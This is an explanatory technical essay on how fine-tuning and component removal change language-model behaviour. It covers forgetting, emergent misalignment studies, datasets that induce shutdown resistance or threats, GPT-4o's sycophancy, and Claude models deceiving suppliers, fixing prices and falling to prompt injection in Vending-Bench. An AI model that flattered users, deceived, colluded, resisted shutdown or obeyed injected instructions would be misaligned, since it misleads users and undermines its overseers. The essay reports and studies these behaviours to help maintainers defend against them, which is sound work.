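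The usual loss for a language model is cross-entropy. For each word in the example answers, the software takes the probability *p* the model gave it and calculates −ln *p*, then averages the results. A word with a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and one with 0.9 gives 0.11. Requests outside the examples don't enter the calculation. Two fine-tuned models can therefore have the same loss even if only one still refuses to explain how to make a weapon.

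A small example shows why this matters when behaviours share weights. Suppose a model scores each request, answering if the score is above zero and refusing if it is below. The score depends on whether the request asks how to make something and whether it is about food, drugs or weapons, and the weights for these four features are (0, 1, −1, −1). A request for a bread recipe has features (1, 1, 0, 0) and scores 1, so the model answers. A request to make an illegal drug has features (1, 0, 1, 0) and scores −1, so the model refuses.

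A maintainer now fine-tunes the model on bread recipes, with a target score of 3. Training changes only the weights of features that appear in the examples. The bread examples contain two features, and their weights each rise by 1, so the model's weights become (1, 2, −1, −1). The bread request now scores 3, the target. The drug request's score has also risen, to 0, and the model is about to answer it, although the training data contained nothing about drugs.

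The original training presumably included refusals, which would have pushed the shared weight back down. The new data has none, so the old behaviour fades. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it can affect habits that nobody would think to test. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked the open model Qwen3-14B about its favourite place, and it named New York City 75.8% of the time. After they fine-tuned it on a comparison dataset not designed to affect any preference, the figure fell to 0.8%.

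### A penalty for departing from the original

One way to limit forgetting is to add a second term to the loss, which grows as the new model departs from the old one:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × *D*.

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. At each position in the text, it sums *p* × ln(*p*/*q*) over every possible next word, where *p* is the new model's probability for that word and *q* is the original's. The sum is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities. The weight λ sets how much differences from the original model count.

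The penalty has to be calculated on some set of texts, and the choice matters. The simplest choice is the fine-tuning examples. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) uses this version. In the bread example, with λ = 1 and squared differences instead of KL divergence, training would minimise (3 − *s*)² + (*s* − 1)², where *s* is the new score for bread, and the minimum is at *s* = 2. The maintainer could instead calculate the penalty on the drug request. Both terms can then reach zero, and training from the original weights arrives at about (0.67, 2.33, −1.67, −1).

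| Training | Bread | Drug | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| No penalty | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Penalty on the bread request | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Penalty on the drug request | 3 | −1 | −0.33 |

The penalty on the bread request halves the side effects, but only because it halves the learning. The penalty on the drug request preserves that refusal completely without reducing learning. It does much less to preserve the refusal of the weapon request, which was not among the penalty texts. The penalty texts are the maintainer's guess about what matters, as is the protected sample in a weight edit.

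### What harmless data does to refusals

Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning on harmless data can make a chat model comply with more harmful requests. Later measurements confirm this, but the size and even the direction of the change vary. Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-14B gave unsafe answers to 40.75% of the attack prompts that Wang, Xu and colleagues used. Training on ordinary instructions with no safety content raised this to 44.85%, while similar data that included discussions of safety raised it only to 41.85%. Secure code raised it to 47.85%, more than insecure code did (45.40%). These differences are small and come from one model, but they don't support the assumption that fine-tuning on harmless data is safe.

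A November 2026 audit looked at models that people had fine-tuned for their own purposes and shared publicly. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared them with the originals on 15 public benchmarks. The table shows the average change in percentage points, where positive numbers are improvements.

| Original model | Versions tested | Refusing harmful requests | Refusing to help with cyberattacks | Answering harmless requests | General ability |
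|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8 | −4.9 | −4.8 | +2.6 | −9.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | +0.7 | −2.3 | −20.1 | −9.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | +1.4 | −8.4 | −3.8 | −13.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 4 | −2.3 | +0.1 | −3.5 | −8.5 |

The first row overstates the loss of refusals. One of the eight versions is the Llama model before its developers trained it to follow instructions, so fine-tuning had not weakened it. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points, and most of that comes from one model that lost 14.2. One of the other versions became 6.2 points safer.

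Averages also hide changes in opposite directions. A version of Qwen3-1.7B fine-tuned to call functions in other software refused harmful requests 18.5 points more often than the original, but did almost 30 points worse at answering harmless ones. A team that tested only for lost refusals would have considered this model an improvement.

The audit can't show how often public fine-tuning damages a model, because Han and Takahashi favoured models with good documentation and deliberately included some whose makers had removed refusals or trained on harmful data. Three language models judged the answers, and all three agreed on only 22.4% of them. The drop in general ability is the most consistent result, appearing in all four families, although the smallest Llama model scored only 16.9% on those tests to begin with.

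### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues described a more dramatic side effect in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The resulting model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Fine-tuning on data like this can, for example, lead a model to suggest self-harm in reply to an everyday lifestyle question.

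*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reproduced the effect and extended it to bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law and personal finance. A GPT-4o model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Models trained on correct answers in the same subjects did not become misaligned.

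The rate depends heavily on the data. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, and asked it general questions. Before fine-tuning, it gave harmful answers less than 0.1% of the time.

| Subject of the training data | Harmful answers after bad examples | Harmful answers after good examples |
|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Medicine | 19.8% | 0.0% |
| Law | 25.3% | 0.3% |
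| Security | 26.3% | 0.1% |

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports misalignment rates between 16.67% and 35% across several models and subjects. Such rates are hard to compare because, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out, they depend on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions. Models with similar overall rates can also misbehave in different ways, so a maintainer needs to measure each behaviour separately.

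A maintainer whose data is correct is unlikely to see this effect at full strength. Data with many errors is a more realistic worry. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI mixed good and bad examples and found mild misalignment when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but only at 75% for code.

### Competing explanations

Forgetting is one possible cause. If fine-tuning erodes refusals and other learned restraint, bad behaviour from pretraining may return. As support, Kaczér and colleagues cite the finding by Betley's group that harmless data can also cause some misalignment, though far less. But forgetting can't be the whole explanation, because the OpenAI team saw similar results in a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the normal version.

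The OpenAI team prefers an explanation based on personas. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker, including malicious and sarcastic ones. Strengthening such a persona lowers the loss on training examples of bad advice by making that advice more likely, but it also affects answers on other subjects. To test this, the team used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates a model's internal signals into many features. One feature, most active on speech by morally questionable characters, had become stronger in the misaligned models. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

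Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute this account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that the effect is ordinary generalisation, which is strongest on prompts that resemble the training data. For 822 test prompts and 12 combinations of model and dataset, they measured how far the original model's internal signals for each prompt were from the average for the training data. The farther away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. When they told a model to act as an evil character instead of fine-tuning it, distance made no difference, which suggests that fine-tuning works differently.

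Rewriting training data in a different format while keeping its content, for instance by turning medical advice into code, reduced misalignment by an average of 52.5%. The internal direction that marked misalignment in one model did not always carry over to another. Removing the direction found with insecure code from a model trained on bad medical advice made that model more misaligned.

These results rule out a single "evil" switch that works the same way in every model. They are weaker evidence against a looser version of the persona account, in which different data strengthens different characters. The OpenAI team had itself found that different datasets led to different patterns of misbehaviour, and that code differed most from the others. For now, the data-based account is more useful to a maintainer because it helps identify which requests to check first, those that resemble the new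 examples in subject or format.

### Ordinary-looking data with unexpected effects

Insecure code at least looks suspicious to a careful reader. In November 2026, the research organisation Transluce released 6,575 small datasets that mostly look ordinary but change a model's behaviour in ways their content doesn't suggest. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection, which covers eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown, threatening the user and answering as if it were the nineteenth century. In one case, the training examples were everyday questions and answers with no sign of distress, but the model trained on them responded to criticism with repeated apologies.

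The researchers found the datasets with an automated search that tested them on one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. They then fine-tuned five other models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset. In 72% of cases, the behaviour became more common in all five, so the effects come mostly from the data and not from a quirk of one model.

The collection shows that many such datasets exist, but not how often a maintainer would come across one by chance, since the researchers were looking for them. The effects are often modest, and some disappear when the researchers repeat the training. But some are real. For example, a business-skills dataset made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

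### Predicting effects before training

The easiest safeguard is to read the data and guess how it will affect the model's behaviour. Ye and colleagues tested how well this works on 64 of their datasets. They asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read examples from several datasets and choose which of the eight behaviours each dataset caused. Four failed an attention check, which left 168 predictions from the other 21. The frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol did the same task.

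| Counted as correct | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any behaviour that the dataset caused | 63% | 86% | 50% |
| Only the behaviour that the search had aimed for | 21% | 57% | 12.5% |

Chance is 50% in the first row because many datasets caused several of the eight behaviours. One of them, resisting shutdown, appeared after training on 67% of the datasets, so someone who always gave that answer would have scored slightly better than the researchers. Much of GPT-5.6 Sol's score also came from this answer, which it usually gave when it missed the intended behaviour. The second row is therefore better evidence that the model had learned something from the data. Larger models were not always better at the task.

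The people and the model both had a list of eight possibilities. A maintainer has no such list, and the effect may be one that nobody would think to include, such as a change in date format. Asking a strong model to review the data takes little effort and requires no knowledge of the original training, but a review that finds nothing is only weak evidence that the data will have no unwanted effect.

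Wang, Xu and colleagues propose a method for predicting how a model would answer after training, using the original model as well as the data. They run the training examples through the model, average its internal signals, and add a multiple of this average to the signals while the model answers test questions. They use these answers as the prediction. The table compares predictions with results for Qwen3-14B, for four datasets that looked harmless but carried a hidden preference.

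| Preference | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The United Kingdom | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method got the direction right in three of the four cases, though it badly underestimated one of them. In the fourth, it predicted a rise, but the preference almost vanished. For unsafe answers, it ranked ordinary instructions as the most harmful dataset, but secure code was the most harmful. The researchers tried a range of multiples and used the best result. A maintainer who doesn't yet know the outcome can't choose the multiple that way, so the method would probably do worse in practice.

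Prediction took about 10% to 27% of the computing time of fine-tuning, depending on the model and dataset. For a small adapter that trains in under an hour, running the training and testing the result is more reliable. Prediction makes more sense for choosing between many candidate datasets or deciding what to test. The distance measure from Li and colleagues helps with deciding what to test. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, likewise found that a model's internal signals before fine-tuning partly predicted its scores on individual questions afterwards. Both methods require access to the weights.

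### Mixing in general data

Mixing general examples with the new ones puts some of the old behaviour back into the loss. Kaczér and colleagues compared this with other safeguards by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the four harmful datasets. A good safeguard would stop misalignment from spreading to general questions but still let the model learn what the examples teach, even when that is bad advice. They also tested whether the model could learn arithmetic in which the symbols for the four basic operations had swapped meanings. The figures below are averages over the four datasets and over three levels of the arithmetic task.

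| Safeguard | Harmful answers, general questions | Incoherent answers, general questions | Harmful answers, trained subject | Swapped arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 34.0% |
| 5% general data, chosen at random | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 33.9% |
| 5% general data, selected | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 35.7% |
| 5% general prompts, answered by the original model | 1.9% | 14.5% | 36.6% | Not reported |
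| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.3% |
| Steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 35.3% |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 35.6% |

*Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares different shares of general data in the fine-tuning mixture, up to a third, which means 50% more examples. A small amount removed most of the misalignment without stopping the model from learning, and required about 5% more training. Larger shares of randomly chosen data reduced misalignment further but made more answers incoherent.

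To select better examples, Kaczér and colleagues looked for answers that the original model found much more likely than several deliberately misaligned models did. They filtered out refusals, which made up many of the top examples and made the fine-tuned model's answers less coherent. Most maintainers don't have misaligned models, but they can use the simpler variant in the fourth row, in which the original model writes answers to general prompts before fine-tuning begins.

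That variant particularly suits an inherited model because the maintainer doesn't need the original training data. The stored answers from the characterization tests can serve the same purpose, provided the maintainer keeps some back for testing and removes known faults. The examples preserve only the kinds of behaviour they contain, so general chat may preserve refusals but not an invoice format.

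The methods in the last two rows work differently. Steering adds an "evil" direction to the model's internal signals during training, so that the weights don't have to move that way. An inoculation prompt does something similar by telling the model during training that it is a malicious assistant. Steering worked well with example answers but failed when Kaczér and colleagues trained a small model on mathematics by rewarding correct results. Accuracy rose from 66% to 91% without steering but fell to 38% with strong steering. Both methods require the maintainer to name the unwanted trait in advance, so they can't be used for constraints that nobody has identified.

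### The penalty in practice

In the same tests, the KL penalty cut harmful answers to general questions from 18.8% to 1.6% and almost eliminated incoherent ones. It did this even though the researchers calculated it only on the fine-tuning examples, and the bread example suggests why. The penalty also nearly halved what the model learned in the trained subject, so there was less change to spread. On the swapped arithmetic, where the right answer contradicts what the original model would say, the model learned almost nothing.

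How much the penalty hinders learning depends on how far the new task is from the old behaviour. On questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers, the model scored 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. In the mathematics test, the penalty reduced accuracy from 91% to 88%. A maintainer who uses it should check that the model has learned the task and try a smaller λ if it hasn't.

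The penalty requires the original model but no information about its training. If the fine-tuning uses an adapter, the software can switch it off to get the original model's outputs, so it doesn't have to keep a second copy of the model in memory. The penalty treats every departure from the original as equally bad, so it preserves the original's faults along with its good behaviour.

Penalties on a particular internal feature seem easier to get around than penalties on the whole output. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites two attempts to penalise a feature. In one, the model got around the penalty by its second pass through the data. In the other, training shifted the same trait to a different internal direction. Completely removing the relevant directions was more robust, at least through a second pass.

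### Checking intermediate versions

The maintainer can save a copy of the weights at regular intervals during training, run the characterization tests on each copy, and stop when the model does the task well enough and before the side effects become unacceptable. The first check should come early, because when the OpenAI team fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmless text written by people, the model became mildly incoherent and misaligned after only five to ten training steps. In their experiments with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own answers, later versions were more misaligned and less coherent.

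Stopping early is a compromise because the task and the side effects often develop together. Zhang and colleagues tried different learning schedules on one dataset. Among the strong versions that had learned the task equally well, they found none with better general behaviour. Checking can therefore warn a maintainer that the data is unsuitable, but it may not lead to a version that is both safe and fully trained.

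Internal signals might reveal a problem earlier than a model's answers do. When the OpenAI team tested mixtures of good and bad data, the persona feature became more active with only 5% bad examples, although the models still gave no misaligned answers. But finding that feature required the weights and an autoencoder trained on pretraining-type text, which few maintainers have. The team also knew what misbehaviour to look for. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports only limited evidence of stable internal signs of emergent misalignment.

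Ordinary tests need only the original model's recorded answers from its developers, but they also need a suitable comparison. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* measures each behaviour as a change from the original model, includes a matched model trained on harmless data, and scores ability separately. Without the ability score, a tester may mistake a loss of ability for a change in behaviour.

### Repairing a fine-tuned model

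If developers discover the damage after training, a little more training may reverse it. The OpenAI team trained a version of GPT-4o that had been fine-tuned on insecure code on about 120 examples of secure code, and misaligned answers fell to 0.1%. The same amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, so the repair data didn't have to match the original subject.

The repair was less complete than these figures suggest. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps. The model repaired with health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* reports a similarly quick recovery, but most of it came from differences in answer length. Once the lengths matched, the models could switch back and forth between aligned and misaligned as the training data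 changed. A maintainer should give repair examples the same typical length as the earlier ones and repeat the tests after any further training.

Han and Takahashi offer a repair that needs no training. They take the original model's internal signals on harmful requests and on harmless ones, and calculate the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is a direction *v*. In selected layers of the fine-tuned model, they replace the output *Wx* with

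*Wx* + λ*v*(*v*ᵀ*Wx*).

The patch multiplies the part of the output that points along *v* by 1 + λ and leaves the rest unchanged. For the small models, λ was 0.2, so the patch strengthened that part by 20%. Calculating the directions took one or two minutes on a single graphics processor. The patch works as an adapter, and the same patch works for every model with the same parent.

On the eight versions of Llama-3.2-1B, the patch raised scores for refusing harmful requests by an average of 8.5 points and lowered scores for answering harmless ones by 2.1. General ability did not change on average. The side effects were larger on Qwen3.5-27B, where refusal scores rose by 5.6 points but scores fell by 7.6 points on harmless requests and 2.5 points on general ability. The patch lowered the overall scores of three Llama versions. The choice of harmless requests also mattered. For one of those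 three versions, replacing them with ordinary instructions turned a 4.8-point loss on harmless requests into a 1.2-point gain.

The patch requires the original aligned model, so a maintainer who hasn't identified the parent can't use it. It also doesn't restore the original behaviour. The patched Llama versions scored 59.3% on average for refusing harmful requests, compared with 55.8% for the original, so the patch had added a new tendency to refuse on top of whatever had survived.

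If the maintainer still has the original weights and the new examples, it is usually better to retrain from those weights with general data mixed in, because a second round of training on the damaged model has side effects of its own. Both kinds of repair also depend on knowing what behaviour to restore. The researchers could restore refusals because they had tests for them, and a maintainer can restore a lost date format only if the earlier record shows that the model once used it.

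## Removing a part whose purpose is not recorded

Most of the changes described so far add something to a model. Maintainers also remove parts, such as an odd line in a prompt, a filter that never seems to block anything, a workaround in the software that runs the model, or training examples that appear to do harm. Often nobody remembers why the part is there.

### Chesterton's fence and Kaufman's stud

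The usual advice comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton's 1929 essay "The Drift from Domesticity". A reformer finds a fence across a road, can't see what it is for and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer refuses permission until the first one can explain why somebody put it there. Once the first reformer knows the fence's purpose, he may decide that the purpose was foolish or no longer applies, and take the fence down. Under this principle, the person who wants to remove something must first find out why it is there.

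Chesterton defended the principle by arguing that people put up fences, usually for a reason, so an observer who sees no reason has probably missed something. That premise holds for a prompt or an output filter, but not for habits that a model picked up from accidents in its data or from its random seed, because nobody put those there on purpose. A maintainer who followed the principle literally could never remove such a habit, because there is no purpose to find.

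Chesterton's principle can also allow unsafe removals. In *Accidentally Load Bearing* (2023), the programmer Jeff Kaufman describes finding a vertical stud in the way while rebuilding a bathroom. He could tell that it belonged to the partition of a closet he no longer needed, which satisfied Chesterton's test. But earlier, badly planned changes to the house had left the stud helping to hold up the second floor. Kaufman adds that a maintainer must also find out what purposes a part has come to serve since it was installed. He has often met the same problem in complex computer systems, where he recommends reading the change history and design documents, then looking closely at how the component fits into the system today.

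Trained models easily develop such dependencies, because each round of training adjusts the weights with everything else already in place. If every fine-tuning example begins with the same odd line of instructions, the model may come to perform well only when that line is present. Nobody chose this dependence, and the person who wrote the line couldn't have known about it.

### Two puzzling lines in Debian's OpenSSL

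In a well-known case from ordinary software, a removal went badly even though the person making it had asked first. Debian is a free operating system, and OpenSSL is a library that many programs use for encryption. In 2006, a tool for finding memory errors kept warning Debian's developers that OpenSSL's random-number generator was reading memory that no program had filled in. The Debian maintainer of the package traced the warnings to two nearly identical lines. He asked on OpenSSL's mailing list about removing them, and admitted that he didn't know how this would affect the generator. An OpenSSL developer replied that he was in favour if it helped with debugging. The maintainer then disabled both lines.

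The lines looked alike but did different jobs. One mixed leftover memory into the generator's pool of randomness, which added so little that the generator could do without it. The other added all the real sources of randomness to the pool. Without it, the only input that still varied was the process number Linux gives each running program, which had at most 32,768 possible values.

For a given type and length of key on a given kind of processor, the generator could therefore produce only about 32,768 different keys. An attacker testing ten per second could test them all in 55 minutes. The faulty version began spreading in September 2006 and reached Ubuntu and other systems based on Debian. Debian did not publish its warning until 13 May 2008.

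In the meantime, each key had the right length and format and encrypted data correctly, so a characterization test that examined keys one at a time would have passed. The fault became visible only when someone compared keys. If process numbers are evenly spread, a collection of 214 keys from different machines has an even chance of containing two that match, which should practically never happen. Some properties of a model are also visible only when outputs are compared. For example, a maintainer who removes a setting that keeps answers varied may find nothing wrong with any single answer.

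### A control that new rewards outweighed

A part can also stop doing its job without anybody removing it. OpenAI described such a case in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, its account of the April 2025 update after which GPT-4o flattered its users. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Developers often train a model with several reward signals, each of which scores its answers differently, and one of the changes added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that people give in ChatGPT.

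Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that the user ratings probably made this worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

For example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.20 higher than a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer 0.12 higher. The honest answer still leads by 0.08 if only one new signal is added, but the flattering answer leads by 0.04 if both are. Training then pushes the model towards flattery, although the primary signal has not changed.

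OpenAI's standard tests and small trials with users gave good results. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery. The company launched the update and began to withdraw it a few days later. It judged afterwards that the primary signal had been restraining flattery, but it gave no controlled comparison of the separate changes with this explanation.

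### A workaround that hid a second fault

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (September 2025) describes the closest AI equivalent of Kaufman's stud. On one type of chip, different steps in choosing the next token (a word or piece of a word) ran at different numerical precision and could identify different tokens as most likely. The most likely token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. Anthropic noticed the problem in December 2024 and added a workaround.

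In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to fix the mismatch in precision. They removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. Removing it exposed a deeper fault that it had been masking by accident. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and for certain batch sizes and configurations that method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

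The engineers had met Chesterton's condition. They knew who had added the workaround and why, and they had good grounds for thinking the reason no longer applied. They didn't know the workaround had a second function, which the records were unlikely to mention because nobody had intended it.

Ordinary testing was also poorly suited to finding the fault, which appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Anthropic's evaluations missed the drop in quality that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. While investigating, the engineers discovered that the exact method was no longer much slower than the approximate one. The approximation no longer served its original purpose, so they replaced it with the exact method.

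### Claude Opus 4.8 and the training it left out

Anthropic also removed part of a model's training in 2026, this time deliberately. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 explains that the previous version, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in withstanding hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and left it out of Opus 4.8.

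The effects showed up in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year, finding suppliers, negotiating by email and setting prices. The score is the final balance. Anthropic gives results at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much reasoning the model writes before acting.

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Change |
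|---|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |
| Max | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |

Anthropic says that removing the training had two effects. Opus 4.8 did not show the same misaligned behaviour in the simulation as Opus 4.7, but it did worse at business because scammers fooled it more easily and it negotiated less well. The training was meant to teach these skills, so their decline was foreseeable. Anthropic was working on new training to recover the skills without the dishonesty.

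Opus 4.8's behaviour improved only partly. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports none of the deception or power-seeking that Andon Labs had seen in other recent Claude models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with competitors, though less often. In one run, it agreed to a cartel and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. When it declined to do something unethical, it tended to cite fear of the consequences.

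### How much of the loss came from the removal

Andon Labs' observations support part of Anthropic's explanation. Opus 4.8 sent roughly thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price Opus 4.8 accepted.

In other failures, Opus 4.8 often left its machine mostly empty, and it rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. Andon Labs suspects a memory problem. When a long task exceeds the model's maximum input length, the software replaces earlier material with a summary and loses detail. At Max effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as it did at High, or as Opus 4.7 did at Max, and the software summarised more than twice as often.

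The balances fit this account. Moving from High to Max reasoning raised Opus 4.7's balance by $2,966 and lowered Opus 4.8's by $2,795. Missing business training might explain why Opus 4.8 was behind at both levels, but it doesn't obviously explain why extra reasoning helped one model and hurt the other. So the 27% gap at High is a better rough guide to the effect of the removal than the 73% gap at Max. Even that gap may have other causes, since the two models' training differs in more than one way. Opus 4.8 also did poorly on Blueprint-Bench 2, another Andon Labs test, from a series on drawing floor plans from photographs, which has little to do with negotiation.

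A second possible drawback concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads, such as a web page or email. The table shows how often attacks succeeded when the models could reason before acting. The safeguards are detectors that Anthropic runs alongside the model.

| Test | Opus 4.7, no safeguards | Opus 4.8, no safeguards | Opus 4.7, with safeguards | Opus 4.8, with safeguards |
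|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, one attempt | 2.3% | 7.0% | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Coding, up to 200 attempts | 60.0% | 57.5% | 25.0% | 37.5% |
| Operating a computer, one attempt | 0.5% | 7.1% | 0.6% | 5.1% |
| Operating a computer, up to 200 attempts | 7.1% | 50.0% | 14.3% | 57.1% |
| Using a browser, share of attempts | 40.0% | 31.5% | 4.2% | 0.5% |

Opus 4.8 was weaker in most of these tests, most clearly when operating a computer. That test has only 14 cases, so its 200-attempt figures without safeguards represent seven successful attacks compared with one. Opus 4.8 did better in the browser tests, but that comparison favours it because professional testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7 and then reused them on the other models.

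Anthropic does not blame the removed training for any of this. In discussing prompt injection, it emphasises that Opus 4.8 mistakes harmless text for an attack less often, and it considers the new balance between missed attacks and false alarms in coding to be an improvement. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz infers the link to the removal in *Claude Opus 4.8*, where he strongly suspects that a model no longer trained against hostile agents will be easier to deceive in general.

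His inference is plausible, since a fraudulent supplier and a hidden instruction both exploit a model's trust in outside text. If he is right, the removed component had an unrecorded purpose, which was to help the model resist prompt injection. But a deliberate adjustment to reduce false alarms would produce a similar pattern. Other signs of reduced wariness are mixed. Opus 4.8 refused fewer malicious tasks when operating a computer (81.7%, compared with 89.3% for Opus 4.7) but more malicious coding requests (95.1%, compared with 91.2%). To settle the question, someone would have to train two versions of Opus 4.8 that differed only in the disputed component.

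Results from later Claude models complicate the idea that honesty has to cost money. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, returned to some deceptive tactics, such as inventing a cheaper competing offer, and still earned less than Opus 4.7 at every effort level. Its balances also stayed in roughly the same range at all levels, so the memory problem may have been specific to Opus 4.8. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Opus 5, released in July, reached a record average balance of $11,182 while making up bids from suppliers.

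Resistance to prompt injection also recovered. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 lists it as the area of agent safety with the largest gains over Opus 4.8. In one outside test, attackers' success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% to 2.0%, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. These results don't show whether Anthropic restored any of the removed training. They do make it less likely that the weakness in Opus 4.8 was an unavoidable consequence of better behaviour, since Anthropic also rates Opus 5 as its best-aligned model on its automated audit.

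### Disable first, then delete

Since the maintainer cannot rule out, from the records or by asking the builders, that something depends on the part, the maintainer has to test this by removing it reversibly. For a filter, a workaround or a line in a prompt, this means adding a switch that turns the part off while leaving it in place. With the part off, the maintainer first runs the characterization tests and then handles a small share of real requests, because faults like the one in Anthropic's sampling code may appear only in real use.

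The Opus 4.8 system card describes how Anthropic removed a reminder from Claude Code, its programming tool, in stages. The tool used to add the reminder to every file the model read, telling the model to consider whether the contents were malicious. Anthropic first dropped the reminder for models on which it had no measurable security benefit, and removed it entirely only after concluding that this was true of every model in the tool. Kaufman's amendment would add a check on everything else the reminder might have affected, such as how the model handles ordinary files.

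Developers cannot switch off part of the training data in a trained model. The nearest equivalent is to train one version with that part and one without it, keeping everything else the same. Because the random seed alone can change behaviour, each version needs several training runs before a small difference is meaningful. This is practical for an adapter. For a large model, developers may have to experiment on a smaller one, and the result may not carry over. In either case, they should keep the removed examples and the old weights.

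Parts should be removed one at a time. The Debian maintainer removed two lines together because they looked alike and triggered the same warning. If he had restored each line separately and compared many keys, he would have seen that only one of the lines mattered.

But testing each part separately against the complete system isn't enough either. Suppose two filters catch mostly the same bad answers. With both running, 1% of bad answers get through. With either one switched off, the figure is still 1%, so each filter looks useless. With both off, it is 9%. The interaction between them is the difference between the four results:

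9 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 8 percentage points.

If two filters catch the same problem, a maintainer who tests removing each one from the original system may conclude that neither is needed and delete both. Testing the second filter after removing the first would show that it is still needed. Additions can also cause problems in combination, as OpenAI learned from changes that each looked good alone.

Testing every combination of parts soon becomes impractical, since ten parts form 45 pairs and 1,024 combinations. A reasonable test plan covers only the pairs whose parts seem to do related jobs, plus the exact combination that will go into use.

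Finally, the switch needs a review date, on which a named person either deletes the part or records why it has to stay. Otherwise the disabled part will stay in the system, and in a few years somebody will find the switch with no record of its purpose. The date should allow for rare uses. If a part matters only for an invoice that arrives in January, a review in November is too early, however many requests the system has handled.

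### How much proof to demand

The fence principle is a convenient excuse for never changing anything, because only the person who wants to remove a part has to give reasons. With a trained model, that person may have no way to find them. Keeping a part can also do harm. Ariane 5 flew with the alignment routine that caused its loss partly because engineers were reluctant to change working software. If Anthropic had kept the disputed training until it understood every effect, it would have continued training a model towards dishonesty.

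The amount of evidence a maintainer needs before removing a part should depend on how hard the damage would be to undo. Suppose that keeping the part costs $1,000 a year, and that the maintainer sees a 5% chance that something important depends on it. If putting it back would limit the loss to $5,000, the expected loss from removing it is 0.05 × $5,000 = $250, and the removal is worth trying without a full explanation of the part. If the loss could reach $500,000 before anyone noticed, the expected loss is $25,000, and the maintainer would need evidence that the probability is below 0.2% to justify removing it.

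These probabilities are guesses, so the calculation can't settle a close case, but it does show why a switch is so useful. Investigation reduces the chance of a loss, often slowly, whereas a switch and close monitoring immediately reduce the size of the loss. This weakens the case for leaving parts in place, because a cautious maintainer can try most removals with little risk instead of debating them.

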